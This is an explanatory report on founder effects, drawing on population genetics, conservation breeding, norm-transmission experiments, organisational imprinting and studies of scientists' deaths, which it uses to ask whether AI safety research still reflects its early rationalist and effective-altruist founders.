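# Founder effects in AI safety research: whether the field's narrow origins still shape its problems, methods and values

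## What is a founder effect, and why is the term used of AI safety?

A founder effect is the loss or shift of variation that occurs when a few members of a larger population start a new one. The term comes from population genetics, where the effect explains why people or birds on a remote island can differ from their mainland relatives even when the difference brings no advantage. People have since applied the term to human groups whose later members share the peculiarities of the first ones. A small and rather unusual set of people began AI safety research around the turn of the century. The field is now much larger, and some people close to it use the term when they ask whether it still shares its founders' choice of problems, their methods and their values.

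### Variants, drift and Mayr's founders

A gene can come in several versions, called alleles or variants. Humans and most other animals carry two copies of each gene, one from each parent, so a population of N individuals holds 2N copies. A variant's frequency is its share of those copies, and a variant reaches fixation when its frequency is 100%. Geneticists usually measure how varied a population is by its heterozygosity, the chance that two randomly chosen copies of the gene differ.

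The frequencies of gene variants change even when no variant is better than another. In *Genetic Drift* (2023), a Stanford University textbook chapter, J. K. Pritchard pictures all the copies of a gene in one large bag. To make the next generation of N individuals, each with two copies, someone draws a copy, notes the variant and puts it back, 2N times. The new frequency is usually close to the old one but not equal to it, and the next generation is drawn using the new frequency. Geneticists call these random changes genetic drift.

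Pritchard's example is Pitcairn Island in the South Pacific, where nine mutineers from the British ship *Bounty* and 20 Polynesians they had kidnapped landed in 1790. Suppose a genetic variant had a frequency of 55% among them. After one generation, the standard deviation of its frequency is the square root of p(1−p)/(2N), where p is the starting frequency and N is the number of people. For 29 people that is about 6.5 percentage points, so anything between 42% and 68% would be unremarkable. For 29,000 people it is about 0.2 points. The frequency keeps changing at random until the variant disappears or reaches 100%, which is called fixation. The chance of fixation equals the variant's current frequency, here 55%.

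The American geneticist Sewall Wright worked out much of this mathematics. His 1931 paper *Evolution in Mendelian Populations* combined selection, mutation, migration and drift in a single formula. In *Statistical Genetics and Evolution*, Wright (1942) attributed drift to "accidents of sampling" and showed that variable genes in an isolated population become fixed at a rate approaching 1/2N per generation. He added that the relevant N is often well below the actual number of individuals, because some parents leave far more offspring than others and because the generations with the fewest individuals affect it most.

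Ernst Mayr, an ornithologist and evolutionary biologist, applied this kind of thinking to colonists in his 1942 book *Systematics and the Origin of Species*. Mayr saw that small populations sometimes show little variation because a single pair, or one fertilised female, started the whole population, rather than because variation was gradually lost. Tim Tyler's essay *The Real Founder Effect* quotes Mayr's passage, which says that such founders brought "only a very small proportion of the variability of the parent population".

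Mayr's example was the reef heron, which comes in a grey form and a white one. White birds make up 10 to 30% of the species over most of its range. Mayr found only grey birds in New Zealand and on the Marquesas Islands, at the edge of that range, but half the birds were white on the Tuamotu Islands, another outpost. Nobody watched the first herons arrive, so the role of chance is inferred from this pattern. A general advantage for one colour at the edge of the range would have shifted the outposts in the same direction, but they differ from the main range in opposite directions, as chance arrivals would produce.

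Mayr later built a much more ambitious theory on the claim about sampling, but that claim does not depend on the theory. *Fifty Years of Progress in Research on Species and Speciation* (Mayr, 1993) describes how founding events might give rise to new species. In this account, inbreeding among the founders removes further variation, genes that used to work together start to interact differently, and in perhaps one founder population in 50, or one in 500, the genetic make-up reorganises. The theory has many detractors, as *Founder Events and Speciation*, from Washington University in St. Louis, acknowledges in describing the biologist Alan Templeton's defence of it.

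Tyler disputes another of Mayr's claims, that small population size produced the dwarf and giant races found on islands. Tyler argues that island colonists meet fewer competitors and can move into ways of life that others had occupied on the mainland. Odd forms would then appear however varied the founders were. Tyler's essay is self-published and offers no data on this point, but the reasoning is fair. A population may be unusual because its founders were unusual or because it met unusual conditions, and its oddity alone does not show which.

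### How much a small founding group loses

If n founders are drawn at random from a population where a variant has frequency p, the chance that none of them carries it is (1−p)^(2n), because each founder has two copies of the gene and each copy has a 1−p chance of not being that variant. With ten founders, a variant at 5% frequency is absent about 36% of the time, and a variant at 1% is absent about 82% of the time.

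Heterozygosity, the chance that two random copies of a gene differ, falls much less. Two copies in the new group trace back to the same parental copy with probability 1/(2n), in which case they must match. The group therefore keeps, on average, 1−1/(2n) of the parent population's heterozygosity, or 95% for ten founders. Losing many rare variants has little effect on heterozygosity because they contribute almost nothing to it. If one variant has a frequency of 99% and the other 1%, two random copies differ only about 2% of the time.

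The same calculation applies again to every generation in which the population stays small. After t generations with n breeding individuals, the share of heterozygosity left is (1−1/(2n))^t. A population that stays at ten breeders for 20 generations keeps about 36% of its heterozygosity. One that starts with ten but doubles every generation keeps about 90% in the long run. A 1975 paper on the mathematics of such episodes, by Masatoshi Nei, Takeo Maruyama and Ranajit Chakraborty, heads the University of Maryland's *Bottleneck Effects* reading list.

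| Founders | Chance of losing a 1% variant | Chance of losing a 5% variant | Chance of losing a 20% variant | Heterozygosity kept at founding | Heterozygosity left after 20 generations at that size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96% | 81% | 41% | 75% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 82% | 36% | 1% | 95% | 36% |
| 50 | 37% | 0.6% | about 0% | 99% | 82% |

Founding a population removes rare variants, and staying small then removes most of the others. People who use "founder effect" loosely tend to confuse these two losses, which need different remedies because rapid growth preserves the variants the founders carried but can't restore those already missing.

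In *What does effective population size tell us about loss of allelic variation?*, Allendorf, Hössjer and Ryman (2024) give an extreme example of the contrast. Researchers had found 45 variants of one gene involved in disease resistance among 50 breeding pairs of Magellanic penguins. Two of those birds, picked at random, would keep 75% of the heterozygosity but at most four of the 45 variants.

*Maintenance of Genetic Diversity in an Introduced Island Population of Guanacos* simulated both losses over time. The simulation started with a herd of 10,000 guanacos, a wild relative of the llama, with variant frequencies taken from real animals in Patagonia. Cutting the herd to 15, to mimic the founding of an island population, reduced the average number of variants per gene site from 12.8 to 9.1, but heterozygosity only from 0.84 to 0.81. A second crash about two decades later reduced the average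 number of variants to 6.6. Heterozygosity again fell only slightly at first, but it kept falling while the herd stayed small and ended at 0.71.

Whether the missing rare variants matter depends on the time scale. Allendorf and colleagues imagine captive birds that breeders are about to release, and a gene that affects how long they can fly. One population has two common variants in equal numbers, worth 1 and 1.1 units of endurance. Another has almost entirely the 1-unit variant, with a 1.2-unit variant at a frequency of 1%. Under selection for endurance, the first population improves faster because selection initially has more variation to act on. The second can eventually reach greater endurance, provided that drift does not eliminate the 1.2-unit variant. A founding group that happened to lack that variant would show no sign of the loss for a long time.

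Sampling also makes the variants that founders do carry more common than they were in the parent population, which accounts for the best-known human cases. Ten founders carry 20 copies of each gene, so any variant present among them has a frequency of at least 5%. A variant at 1% in the parent population is absent from 82% of such groups and averages about 5.5% in the others.

Tristan da Cunha, a group of islands in the middle of the South Atlantic, is one such case. A few British colonists settled there around 1814, and one of the early settlers apparently carried a gene variant that causes retinitis pigmentosa, a progressive blindness, in anyone who inherits it from both parents. In 1961 most of the islanders' genes still came from 15 ancestors. Of 232 people tested that year, four had the disease, or 1 in 58, compared with about 1 in 4,000 worldwide.

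Sampling explains part of this. Fifteen people carry 30 copies of a gene between them, so a variant present in one copy has a frequency of 3.3%. If the islanders had then paired off at random, 1 child in 900 would have received two copies of the variant, which is more than four times the world figure. Drift in a tiny population and marriages between relatives presumably raised the rate further, to 1 in 58, though with only four patients the exact rate means little.

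A population bottleneck follows the same formulas but happens differently. In a bottleneck the whole population shrinks, as when a typhoon in 1775 left about 20 people alive on the Pacific atoll of Pingelap, where roughly one islander in ten now has complete colour blindness. In a founding event a few individuals leave and the parent population survives. Variants the founders did not carry still exist in that population, and later migrants can bring them in, which geneticists call gene flow. People who speak of founder effects in AI safety mean a founding event. Economics, law, sociology and the rest of computer science still existed after a few people started to write about the dangers of advanced AI, so others could later bring in whatever those people had left out.

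### AI safety and the communities around it

AI safety is research meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. Its boundaries are disputed, notably with AI ethics, a field with its own venues and history that studies harms such as discrimination, loss of privacy and unaccountable decisions. Alignment is the part of AI safety that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers or users intend. Much of the early work grew out of concern about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

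That concern was common in two overlapping communities. The rationalist community is the network of people around the forum LessWrong and related blogs who are interested in reasoning well and in risks from AI. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Many of its members hold some form of longtermism, the view that positively affecting the far future is a key moral priority. Longtermists consider extinction far worse than other disasters because it also prevents all later generations from existing, so they can rank research to make it slightly less likely above work on harms that are certain and present.

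This report tests the claim that AI safety research is still shaped by its founders because of who they happened to be. The founders here are the people who did, published or funded research on risks from advanced AI between about 1996 and 2016. Their ideas may instead have lasted because they were good, or because any group that thought hard about the subject would have reached them.

Effective altruists use the term "founder effects", and in one online exchange they argued over whether they were using it correctly. One participant thought the biological meaning was too specific for people to have borrowed it on purpose, and suspected they had confused the term with "founder's syndrome", the trouble an organisation gets into when its founder keeps too much power. The participant then looked for early uses, found that the oldest one explicitly referred to biology, and conceded that the guess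 was probably wrong.

Another participant thought the borrowed meaning was close enough to the original, since unusual individuals start a group that keeps some of their peculiarities as it grows. They added that effective altruists use the term mainly for traits that arose by chance, such as liking Harry Potter, rather than for traits one would expect in such a group, such as liking abstract thought.

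The exchange supports the defence of the usage better than the suspicion that it confuses a founder effect with founder's syndrome. That suspicion was still useful, because the two can look alike from outside. Founder's syndrome needs a founder who is still in charge and should fade once that person leaves, whereas a founder effect would outlast the founders. Several of the people who shaped early AI safety research are still active in it, so their present influence could easily be mistaken for a founder effect.

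### Founders who select themselves

The analogy is weakest in assuming, as all the arithmetic above does, that the founders are a random sample. That may be roughly true of herons in a storm, but it is often doubtful even in biology. Wright noted in passing that immigrants are unlikely to be a random draw from the whole species and that migration may be selective. Tyler discusses this in a companion essay, *The Founder Selection Effect*. Animals that swim to an island are likely to be stronger swimmers, fatter and better insulated, or simply more inclined to enter the water. This selection would make the island population differ from its parent population even without sampling error.

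The people who took up AI risk when it offered few jobs and little prestige did so because something about the subject, or about the others discussing it, appealed to them. They selected themselves, whereas the standard formulas for biological founder effects treat founders as a random sample. Those formulas would have to be changed to account for self-selection.

Suppose that 5% of a parent population holds a certain view, and that these holders are ten times as likely as everyone else to join a new group. If p is the holders' share of the parent population and k is how many times as likely they are to join, their expected share of the founders is kp/(kp+1−p), or about 34% here. The chance that a group of ten contains no holder is about 60% if the group is random, but about 1.5% if it is self-selected. (The exponent is now n rather than 2n, because a person has two copies of a gene but,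 in this simple picture, one view.)

Suppose half the parent population holds a view, but these people are only a tenth as likely to join the new group as everyone else. A randomly sampled group of ten would include none of them about 0.1% of the time, compared with 39% for a self-selected group. The numbers are invented, but they show that self-selection can easily exclude a common view, which the random sampling in the biological model rarely does.

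A larger founding group reduces sampling error but not the skew from self-selection. Among a thousand founders chosen at random, the share holding the 5% view would be very nearly 5%. If the thousand selected themselves, the share would still be about 34%, with less random variation around that figure than in a smaller group. Later growth does not correct the skew either if new recruits join for the same reasons as the founders.

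Self-selection also blurs the second participant's distinction between traits the founders happened to have and traits one would expect them to have. A liking for abstract thought could plausibly draw someone to a subject that for years consisted mostly of abstract argument, so finding it among the founders is no surprise. A liking for Harry Potter has no such connection to the subject, but it need not be pure chance, because Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk and the founder of LessWrong, also wrote a long and popular Harry Potter fan fiction that led some of its readers to the community. People who come for one reason also bring their training, their politics, their favourite kind of proof and their sense of which harms are serious. These accompanying traits are the nearest human equivalent of the variants that founders carry to an island by accident.

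Establishing a founder effect in AI safety takes more than showing that the field began with a small group and still resembles it. It also requires knowing who could have joined but did not, and whether the founders' distinctive traits led them to the subject or were incidental to their interest in it.

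## What keeps a founder effect in place in living populations, and what undoes it?

A founder effect in AI safety would have had to survive rapid growth and the arrival of many newcomers. Biologists have studied how founder effects hold up under both, but they usually come across an unusual island population long after its founders died and have to guess who the founders were. A few cases need less guesswork because researchers chose the founders or zoos recorded every birth.

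### Seven pairs of lizards

In September 2004, the storm surge from Hurricane Frances submerged several small islands near Great Abaco in the Bahamas and wiped out their lizards. *Founder Effects Persist Despite Adaptive Differentiation* (Kolbe, Leal and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment on seven of these islands. In May 2005, the researchers put one male and one female brown anole on each, chosen at random from lizards caught on a larger island, Iron Cay. They measured the founders, took tissue samples and kept returning for four years. They also followed 12 nearby islands that already had lizards.

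They concentrated on hind-leg length because they knew how selection acts on it. Long legs make an anole faster on broad surfaces such as tree trunks, and short legs make it more agile on twigs. Plants on Iron Cay averaged 3.8 metres tall and 11 centimetres thick, while the averages on the seven small islands were at most 1.1 metres and 5.4 centimetres. If selection mattered most, legs would shorten on every island to match the local vegetation. If the founders mattered most, legs would be longer than on Iron Cay on some islands and shorter on others, regardless of the vegetation.

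Both processes mattered. A year after the founding, the new populations had on average 46% fewer gene variants than Iron Cay and 23% less heterozygosity, close to the 25% loss that the sampling formula gives for a single pair. Leg length differed between the islands, and perch thickness did not explain the differences. Over the next three years, legs shortened on all seven islands, by 6.5% in males and 4% in females, which was five times the change on the 12 comparison islands. Yet the islands' ranking by leg length was nearly the same in 2009 as in 2006.

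Lizards that grow up on twigs develop somewhat shorter legs without any genetic change, so the shortening might not have been evolution. Kolbe and colleagues answer that this effect would have appeared in the first generation born on the islands, and that the differences in leg length were three to five times larger than any produced by raising lizards on narrow and broad surfaces in the laboratory.

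The evidence that founder differences persisted is weaker than the evidence that legs shortened. It comes from only seven islands over four years, and the link between leg lengths in 2006 and 2009 is barely significant (p = 0.046). The islands also had similar vegetation, so selection pushed all the populations in the same direction and was unlikely to change their order. The team thought that selection might eventually erase the differences. The founders accounted for the differences among the small islands, but selection accounted for most of the gap between those islands and Iron Cay.

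Fast growth helped preserve the gene variants the founders had brought. The populations grew 13-fold on average in two years, and of the 42 cases the team could check (six gene sites on each of seven islands), only one showed a net loss of variants after the founding.

Immigration should have made the islands less distinct. About 11% of the lizards the team sampled in 2007 and 2009 were apparently new immigrants, but the islands remained as distinct as before. If immigrants from the parent population make up a share m of each generation and breed as successfully as residents, the difference in a variant's frequency between the two populations is multiplied by 1−m each generation. At 11%, half the difference would disappear in about six generations, and at 1% it would take 69. The experiment was probably too short to show this, or the immigrants left few offspring.

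### Birds that arrived in flocks

Two founders is close to the minimum, and natural colonists often arrive in larger numbers. The silvereye, a small songbird of Australia and the south-west Pacific, has spread from island to island in historical times, and Mayr used it as an example in his original account of the founder effect. Clegg, Degnan and colleagues (2002), in *Genetic consequences of sequential founder events by an island-colonizing bird*, compared populations along this documented route. A single colonisation had no detectable effect on heterozygosity or the number of genetic variants. Diversity approached the low level of long-established island populations only after four or five colonisations in a row.

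Computer simulations suggested that this was because the colonists had arrived in fairly large flocks. For the recent colonies, a model with a sharp founding event fitted the data no better than one in which drift removed variation gradually. Clegg and colleagues concluded that repeated foundings and long-term drift had mattered more than any single arrival.

The same species can show a much stronger effect when fewer birds start the population. Guild, a resident of French Polynesia, released silvereyes there in 1937 without recording how many, but their descendants' genes indicate a small number. *Rapid morphological divergence following a human-mediated introduction* describes large changes in the birds' measurements since then. Drift alone could account for most of them, though the genetic analysis also found signs of selection.

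A small group may also be a fair sample. In 2009 conservationists took 11 frogs from the Caribbean island of Montserrat to start a captive population. *Dynamics and genetics of a disease-driven species decline to near extinction* compared these frogs with 100,000 random sets of 11 drawn from 74 wild frogs and found that their genetic diversity was well within the normal range. This rules out any obvious skew in which frogs were caught, but the 11 could still have lacked many rare variants, because the random sets were just as small.

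### Why thirteen founders may count as three

The number of founders overstates diversity when a few of them have most of the descendants. Lacy (1989), in *Analysis of founder representation in pedigrees*, introduced a correction called founder equivalents: the number of equally contributing founders that would be expected to give the same genetic diversity. If p_i is the share of the present population's genes that comes from founder i, the formula is

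founder equivalents = 1 / Σ p_i²

The sum of the founders' squared contributions is the chance that two randomly drawn gene copies come from the same founder. With n equal founders that chance is 1/n, so dividing 1 by the sum gives n. If five founders contribute 50, 20, 10, 10 and 10%, the sum is 0.25 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.32, so they are equivalent to about 3.1 equal founders.

This still assumes that all of each founder's genes survive in the population. A founder with a single offspring passes on only half of them, and later generations may lose more. *Inbreeding and its genetic and evolutionary consequences in red tilapia* gives a stricter measure, founder genome equivalents, which divides each p_i² by the fraction of that founder's genes still present. If all of the main founder's genes survive in the example, but only half of everyone else's, the sum rises to 0.39 and the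 five founders count as about 2.6 founder genome equivalents.

These numbers can diverge widely, as they did in Przewalski's horse, an Asian wild horse that vanished from the wild in the 1960s. All the horses alive in 1990 descended from 13 founders. In *Przewalski's Horse Global Conservation Plan*, Seal, Foose and colleagues (1990) calculated what was left in each region's captive herd.

| Captive herd | Founder equivalents | Founder genomes surviving | Founder genome equivalents |
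|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 5.85 | 4.61 | 2.84 |
| Europe | 9.54 | 5.14 | 4.57 |
| United Kingdom | 10.15 | 3.71 | 3.56 |
| Soviet Union | 5.60 | 4.28 | 3.50 |

The middle column adds up the surviving fraction of each founder's genes. British zoos had the most even founder shares but had lost the most genes, so even shares reveal little about how much has been lost. The North American herd had kept more genes, but its founders' shares were so uneven that it had less genetic diversity than three newly caught wild horses. Its managers could even out the shares by breeding the neglected lines, whereas British zoos could recover missing genes only by importing horses. Seal and colleagues recommended exchanging horses between regions and set each founder's target share in proportion to how much of its genome survived.

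Every transfer to a new zoo is also a small founding event. The captive population of Cuvier's gazelles began in Spain with four animals. *Analysing the pedigree to identify undesirable losses of genetic diversity* found that one of the four lines had never reached North America, where a single male accounted for 51% of the gene pool.

### Pairing animals to keep rare lineages

The black-footed ferret, a North American predator of prairie dogs, has perhaps the best-known captive breeding programme. Wildlife agencies caught the last wild animals at Meeteetse, Wyoming, in the 1980s. Seven of the 18 captured ferrets became founders. Wisely, Ryder and colleagues (2015) explain in *A Road Map for 21st Century Genetic Restoration* that those seven carried 70 to 85% of the genetic variation at Meeteetse.

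Managers choose mates by mean kinship, the average relatedness of one animal to the whole population. A ferret from a line with few descendants has a low mean kinship, so managers give it priority for breeding, and its line becomes more common. After more than 25 years and over 8,700 ferrets, the population still had 86% of the founders' gene diversity. Most of the loss probably occurred in the first few generations, when there were few animals to pair.

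The method slows drift, but it can't supply variants that the seven founders lacked, and it can hide some that they carried. Eight pairs of California condors have produced 12 chicks with 14 tail feathers instead of the usual 12, a trait that apparently needs two copies of a variant and does no known harm. Pryor and Ralls (2017), in *Fourteen tail feathers*, traced it to at least seven of the condor population's 13 founders. They add that pairing unrelated birds makes such traits appear less often, so the condors probably carry variants for other such traits that nobody has noticed.

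### Migrants, mutations and frozen cells

Migrants can undo a founder effect quickly. In 1995 managers released eight female pumas from Texas among the last 20 to 25 Florida panthers, which had heart defects, undescended testicles and falling birth rates. By 2015, according to Wisely and colleagues, there were 100 to 160 panthers and the defects had become less common. The rise in numbers might have had other causes too, but the decline in inherited defects is hard to explain without the new genes.

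The wolves of Scandinavia needed even fewer newcomers. Two animals founded the population in the early 1980s, and for most of the decade it was a single breeding pack of fewer than ten. One immigrant male began to breed in 1991. Carles Vilà and colleagues showed in 2003 that his genes spread rapidly and heterozygosity rose, while the population grew to roughly a hundred within about ten years.

Mutation undoes a founder effect far more slowly. The roughly 650 black-footed ferrets alive today have 1,300 copies of each gene. If one copy in 100,000 mutates per generation, a new variant of a particular gene appears about once in 77 generations. Unless selection favours it, that variant has a 1 in 1,300 chance of replacing every other version in the population.

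When no parent population remains, stored tissue can sometimes take its place. A black-footed ferret called Willa died in 1988 and left no living descendants, but the San Diego Zoo had frozen some of her cells. According to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Advancements for Black-footed Ferret Conservation Continue with New Offspring from Cloned Ferret* (2024), the samples contain three times the genetic diversity of the current population. Scientists have produced three clones from them. One, Antonia, gave birth to three kits in 2024, and two survived, which in effect makes Willa the population's eighth founder.

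Artificial insemination with frozen sperm had improved diversity much less, by about 0.2%. vonHoldt, James and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving conservation*, conclude that conventional breeding has failed to restore enough diversity in the ferrets. Some of them work for Colossal Biosciences, a company that sells this kind of technology, but their point about breeding follows from the arithmetic. It doesn't settle whether the cloned line will make ferrets healthier, and in 2024 there were no plans to release Antonia or her kits.

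### Why newcomers may fail to change a population

Panthers and wolves were few when the migrants came, so the migrants' genes made up an unusually large share of the next generation. Migrants contribute much less when a habitat is full. The first pair on an empty island supplies all of the population's genes. If an equally healthy pair lands when 500 pairs already live there and the island has no room for more, it will supply about 0.2% on average, and drift will then probably remove most of its variants. The first pair has this advantage because it arrived first and multiplied, even if it is no better adapted.

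In 2013 the biologists Jonathan Waters, Ceridwen Fraser and Godfrey Hewitt called this pattern "founder takes all" and used it to explain why neighbouring populations can stay genetically distinct even when individuals can easily move between them. Bull kelp at Turakirae Head in New Zealand may be an example. After an earthquake disturbed the shore, two lineages seem to have recolonised different stretches, and each then kept the other out by occupying the rock.

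This makes past migration hard to measure. If newcomers arrive every year but leave no descendants, a researcher studying the residents' genes would conclude that hardly anyone came. If a disaster kills the residents, outsiders have room to settle, and researchers can then see how many were arriving all along.

Newcomers can also do harm when they breed successfully. Genes that have evolved apart may not work well together, or may suit different climates, and geneticists call the resulting harm outbreeding depression. The textbook case is the ibex of the Tatra Mountains in Czechoslovakia. Managers added animals from Turkey and the Sinai to a herd that had come from Austria, and the hybrids mated too early in the year. Their young were born in February, the coldest month, and the herd died out. Outbreeding depression is most likely when the lines have been separate for a long time or live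 in very different places. The Texas pumas, by contrast, came from a neighbouring population of the same species.

Efforts to remove foreign genes can also do harm. One of the 13 founders of the Przewalski's horse population was a domestic mare, and for decades breeders tried to remove horses that did not look like the last wild ones. Together, the founders carried at most 26 distinct copies of each gene. According to an estimate published by Seal and colleagues, about 10.5 of these survived, of which only 0.57 came from the mare. Excluding all her descendants would also have removed 2.61 copies from wild founders that no other horses carried, or more than a quarter of the population's remaining wild variation.

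### How much can founders explain?

Mayr theorized that founding events can create new species. Alan Templeton's 1980 version of the theory was more restricted, requiring founders from a large and varied population, rapid growth after the founding, and a few genes with large effects.

In 1984, Nicholas Barton and Brian Charlesworth challenged the idea that founding events produce new species, arguing that a single event is unlikely to create a strong barrier to interbreeding. Two combinations of genes may each work well although mixtures of them work badly. To become a new species, a founder population has to move from one good combination to the other through the bad mixtures, against selection. If the mixtures are only slightly worse, chance may carry the population through, but its hybrids with the parent population will also be only slightly worse, so the two can go on interbreeding.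 If the mixtures are much worse, the barrier between the populations would be strong, but chance would hardly ever carry a population through them.

The evidence since then has mostly favoured the critics. Pruett and Winker (2005) noted that models had predicted large losses of diversity and rapid divergence after foundings, but that laboratory and natural populations, including the silvereyes, often showed neither. This is consistent with the lizard experiment, where founders had a measurable effect on leg length, because a founder effect can be real and still explain only a small part of why a population is the way it is.

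Present conditions may matter more than ancestry even where the founders are known. *No black-footed ferrets found in Meeteetse* (Koshmrl, 2026) attributes the animals' absence from their old home mainly to plague and to a drought that had reduced the prairie dogs they eat. Greater genetic diversity might help ferrets resist disease, but it would not make up for the loss of prey.

A founder effect is most likely to last under these conditions:

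- The founders were few, or a small number of them left most of the descendants.
- The population grew quickly, so drift had little time to alter what the founders had brought.
- Few outsiders came, or they came after the founders' descendants had filled the available space.
- Selection did not act on the founders' peculiarities, or pushed every population in the same direction.
- The parent population disappeared, or nobody brought back the variants that the founders had left behind.

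## Do ideas and organisations show founder effects?

A norm lasts only if newcomers keep adopting it, whereas genes pass from parent to child whether or not they are useful. Psychologists have measured how long a norm can last by introducing one to a laboratory group and then replacing the group's members.

### A planted norm

The experiments rely on an illusion in which a small stationary light seems to move in a completely dark room. People can't tell how far, so their estimates are easy to shift. The psychologist Muzafer Sherif used the illusion to study social norms in the 1930s. In *An Experimental Approach to the Study of Attitudes*, he reports that a person whose estimates centre on about three inches tends to move to five or six after the experimenter remarks that they are too low.

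Robert Jacobs and Donald Campbell published the classic experiment on groups with changing members in 1961. They formed small groups made up mostly of confederates, people secretly working with them, who said that the light moved 15 or 16 inches. People judging without confederates put it at a little under four inches. After each round of estimates, one member left and a new one arrived. The confederates left first, followed by whichever participant had been there longest, and each replacement counted as a generation.

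The first real participants went along with the confederates' exaggerated estimates. Estimates stayed noticeably inflated for four or five generations after the last confederate had left, among people who had never met one, and then returned to normal.

This is a short-lived founder effect. The norm faded because each newcomer looked at the light and moved the group's estimate towards what they saw. Nobody argued against the norm or brought in a rival one from outside. The planted estimate was about 12 inches too high. If each generation passes on 70% of the excess it inherits, 2 inches are left after five generations and a third of an inch after ten. The 70% is invented, but any constant share below 100% gives the same kind of decline. Genetic drift doesn't pull a neutral variant back in this way, so on average the variant stays at the frequency the founders gave it.

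Jacobs and Campbell concluded that social influence alone can't sustain an arbitrary tradition, so beliefs that persist must have some value to the people who hold them. A follow-up by Karl Weick and David Gilfillan fits that view. They taught groups different strategies for the same task, and later generations passed on an effective one but soon abandoned a more complicated one.

The conclusion is probably too strong. MacNeil (1967), in *Power of Status in Norm Formation Under Differing Conditions of Group Solidarity*, called the 1961 work "nonconclusive" and argued that the result depends on how far the planted norm is from what people would say anyway. Extreme norms fail or quickly drift back, but moderate ones may last. Fifteen inches is four times the natural estimate, so each newcomer can easily feel that the group is exaggerating. Newcomers would have less reason to correct a founder's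 mild bias.

Whether people can check their work also matters. In a later experiment, chains of people built towers, and each person could learn from earlier builders. The experimenters measured some towers immediately, but for others they waited five minutes and tried to topple the tower first, so builders could not easily tell whether a new design would score well. Scores rose steadily over the generations when measurement was immediate but hardly rose when it was delayed. With delayed measurement, the towers in each chain also looked more like one another and less like those in other chains. Arguments about the dangers of AI systems that nobody has built yet are closer to the delayed condition, because it may take years to learn whether an unusual idea was good.

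The laboratory results don't translate directly into years, because a generation in these experiments lasts minutes and the participants are strangers with nothing at stake. In a research field, five generations of supervisors and students could take several decades, so even a norm that faded in as few generations as the one about the 15-inch light might still be visible throughout the careers of most people now in the field.

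### How founding marks a company

Organisation researchers have looked for longer-lasting effects in companies and industries. They call the lasting mark of founding conditions imprinting, a word borrowed from the study of young birds that follow the first moving thing they see. The idea goes back to a 1965 essay by the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe, *Social Structure and Organizations*. *Historicizing Imprinting* says that traits an organisation acquires at its founding can survive growth, new managers and entry into new markets.

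Stinchcombe compared American industries by the period in which they arose. Industries older than the factory, such as farming and construction, still relied heavily on self-employed people and unpaid relatives in the mid-twentieth century. Industries that arose later had more clerks and professional managers. Stinchcombe suggested that an old form might persist because it is still the best one for the job, because tradition and vested interests protect it, or because the organisation faces no serious competition. In the first case, the form's age is not evidence of a founder effect. A farm may rely on relatives because that suits farming, regardless of when farming began.

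The Stanford Project on Emerging Companies can separate the influence of founders from that of the period much better, because its firms began in the same region, in related industries and within a few years of each other. From the mid-1990s, James Baron, Michael Hannan and Diane Burton followed nearly 200 young technology firms in Silicon Valley. They asked how each founder had originally planned to keep employees, choose recruits and control the work.

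The answers clustered into a few employment models. Just under a third of the founders had what the team called an engineering model, which meant challenging work, hiring for specific skills and control by colleagues. About one in seven had a commitment model and wanted to hire people who fitted in and would stay because they felt attached to the company. Smaller groups built the firm around a few stars, formal rules or the founder's personal orders. About a third matched none of these.

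Years later, firms whose founders had favoured formal rules employed more managers and administrators for their size than firms that began with a commitment model. Firms that changed their founder's model lost more staff than firms that kept it. These differences between founders are closer to a biological founder effect than Stinchcombe's differences between eras, because each company inherited one of several models available at the time.

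None of the companies founded on the commitment model failed during the study. This is the project's most quoted result, but it rests on only about two dozen companies. If each of 23 companies had a 10% chance of failing, all of them would survive about 9% of the time. Failures could also bias the evidence that founders' choices persist. If changing the model makes a company more likely to fail, the companies still in business will mostly be those that never changed, and researchers who study only them will overestimate how hard a founder's choices are to undo.

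Christopher Marquis and András Tilcsik reviewed the research on imprinting in 2013. In their definition, quoted in *Imprinting Effects of Entrepreneurs in Family Owned Firms*, an organisation takes on features of its surroundings during "a brief period of susceptibility" and keeps them even though the surroundings later change a great deal. The review gives no overall effect size, and the studies it covers measure such different things that an average would mean little.

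The definition is about surroundings, whereas a biological founder effect depends on which individuals happened to arrive. Two groups of different people might carry the same imprint if they started at the same time. Marquis applied this idea to American banks in *The Dynamics of Organizational Imprinting*. Marquis expected that banks founded where conditions encouraged coordination between units would have learned a skill that later affected their growth through acquisitions. Marquis treated this skill separately from the resources a bank had at its founding, which can lead to growth without any imprint.

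Organisations can also be imprinted after their founding. Marquis (2019), in *Theorizing Historical Processes*, lists other susceptible periods, such as going public or changing the main business, and adds that imprints can last for hundreds of years. If both claims are right, an organisation can carry imprints from several periods, and a trait that people attribute to its founders may date from a later one.

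Companies also have descendants, because employees leave to start firms of their own. *Imprinting through inheritance* traced these family trees across two eras with different values and conditions, and measured how entrepreneurial the firms were. Founding-era conditions strongly affected the first generation of firms but had no direct influence on later generations, each of which resembled the one before it. An era's influence therefore lasts only as long as each generation copies its predecessor, much as in the dark room.

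### When a leading scientist dies

Research fields rarely have a founding date, and nobody can assign founders to them at random, so economists have studied the deaths of prominent scientists instead. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) took the title of *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* from the physicist Max Planck's remark that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. Among 12,935 elite life scientists in the United States, they found 452 who had died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research. The median age at death was 61, and about 40% of the deaths were sudden.

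To define a subfield, the team took a paper from the last five years of a star's life and used software to collect the articles most like it. The software compared keywords, titles and abstracts, not citations or collaborations. This gave 3,076 small subfields that had lost a star. The team built 31,142 control subfields in the same way, starting from papers by living stars whose ages were within five years of the dead stars'. These papers matched the originals on journal and year and had similar numbers of authors and citations. The two sets of subfields followed similar paths until the deaths.

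Afterwards, papers by the star's former co-authors fell by 20.7% relative to the controls, and papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. The total number of papers barely changed. Both effects grew over time, and after five years the outsiders' gain had fully offset the co-authors' decline. Grants from the US National Institutes of Health followed the same pattern.

In absolute terms the change is small. People who had never worked with the star published only about 3.3 papers a year in the average subfield, and one of the team's estimates puts the increase at 0.4 papers a year. But the extra papers tended to be highly cited. The number among the most cited 1% of biomedical articles rose by about 38%, while the number in the least cited quarter did not rise. Most of the extra papers' authors had published little or nothing in the subfield before.

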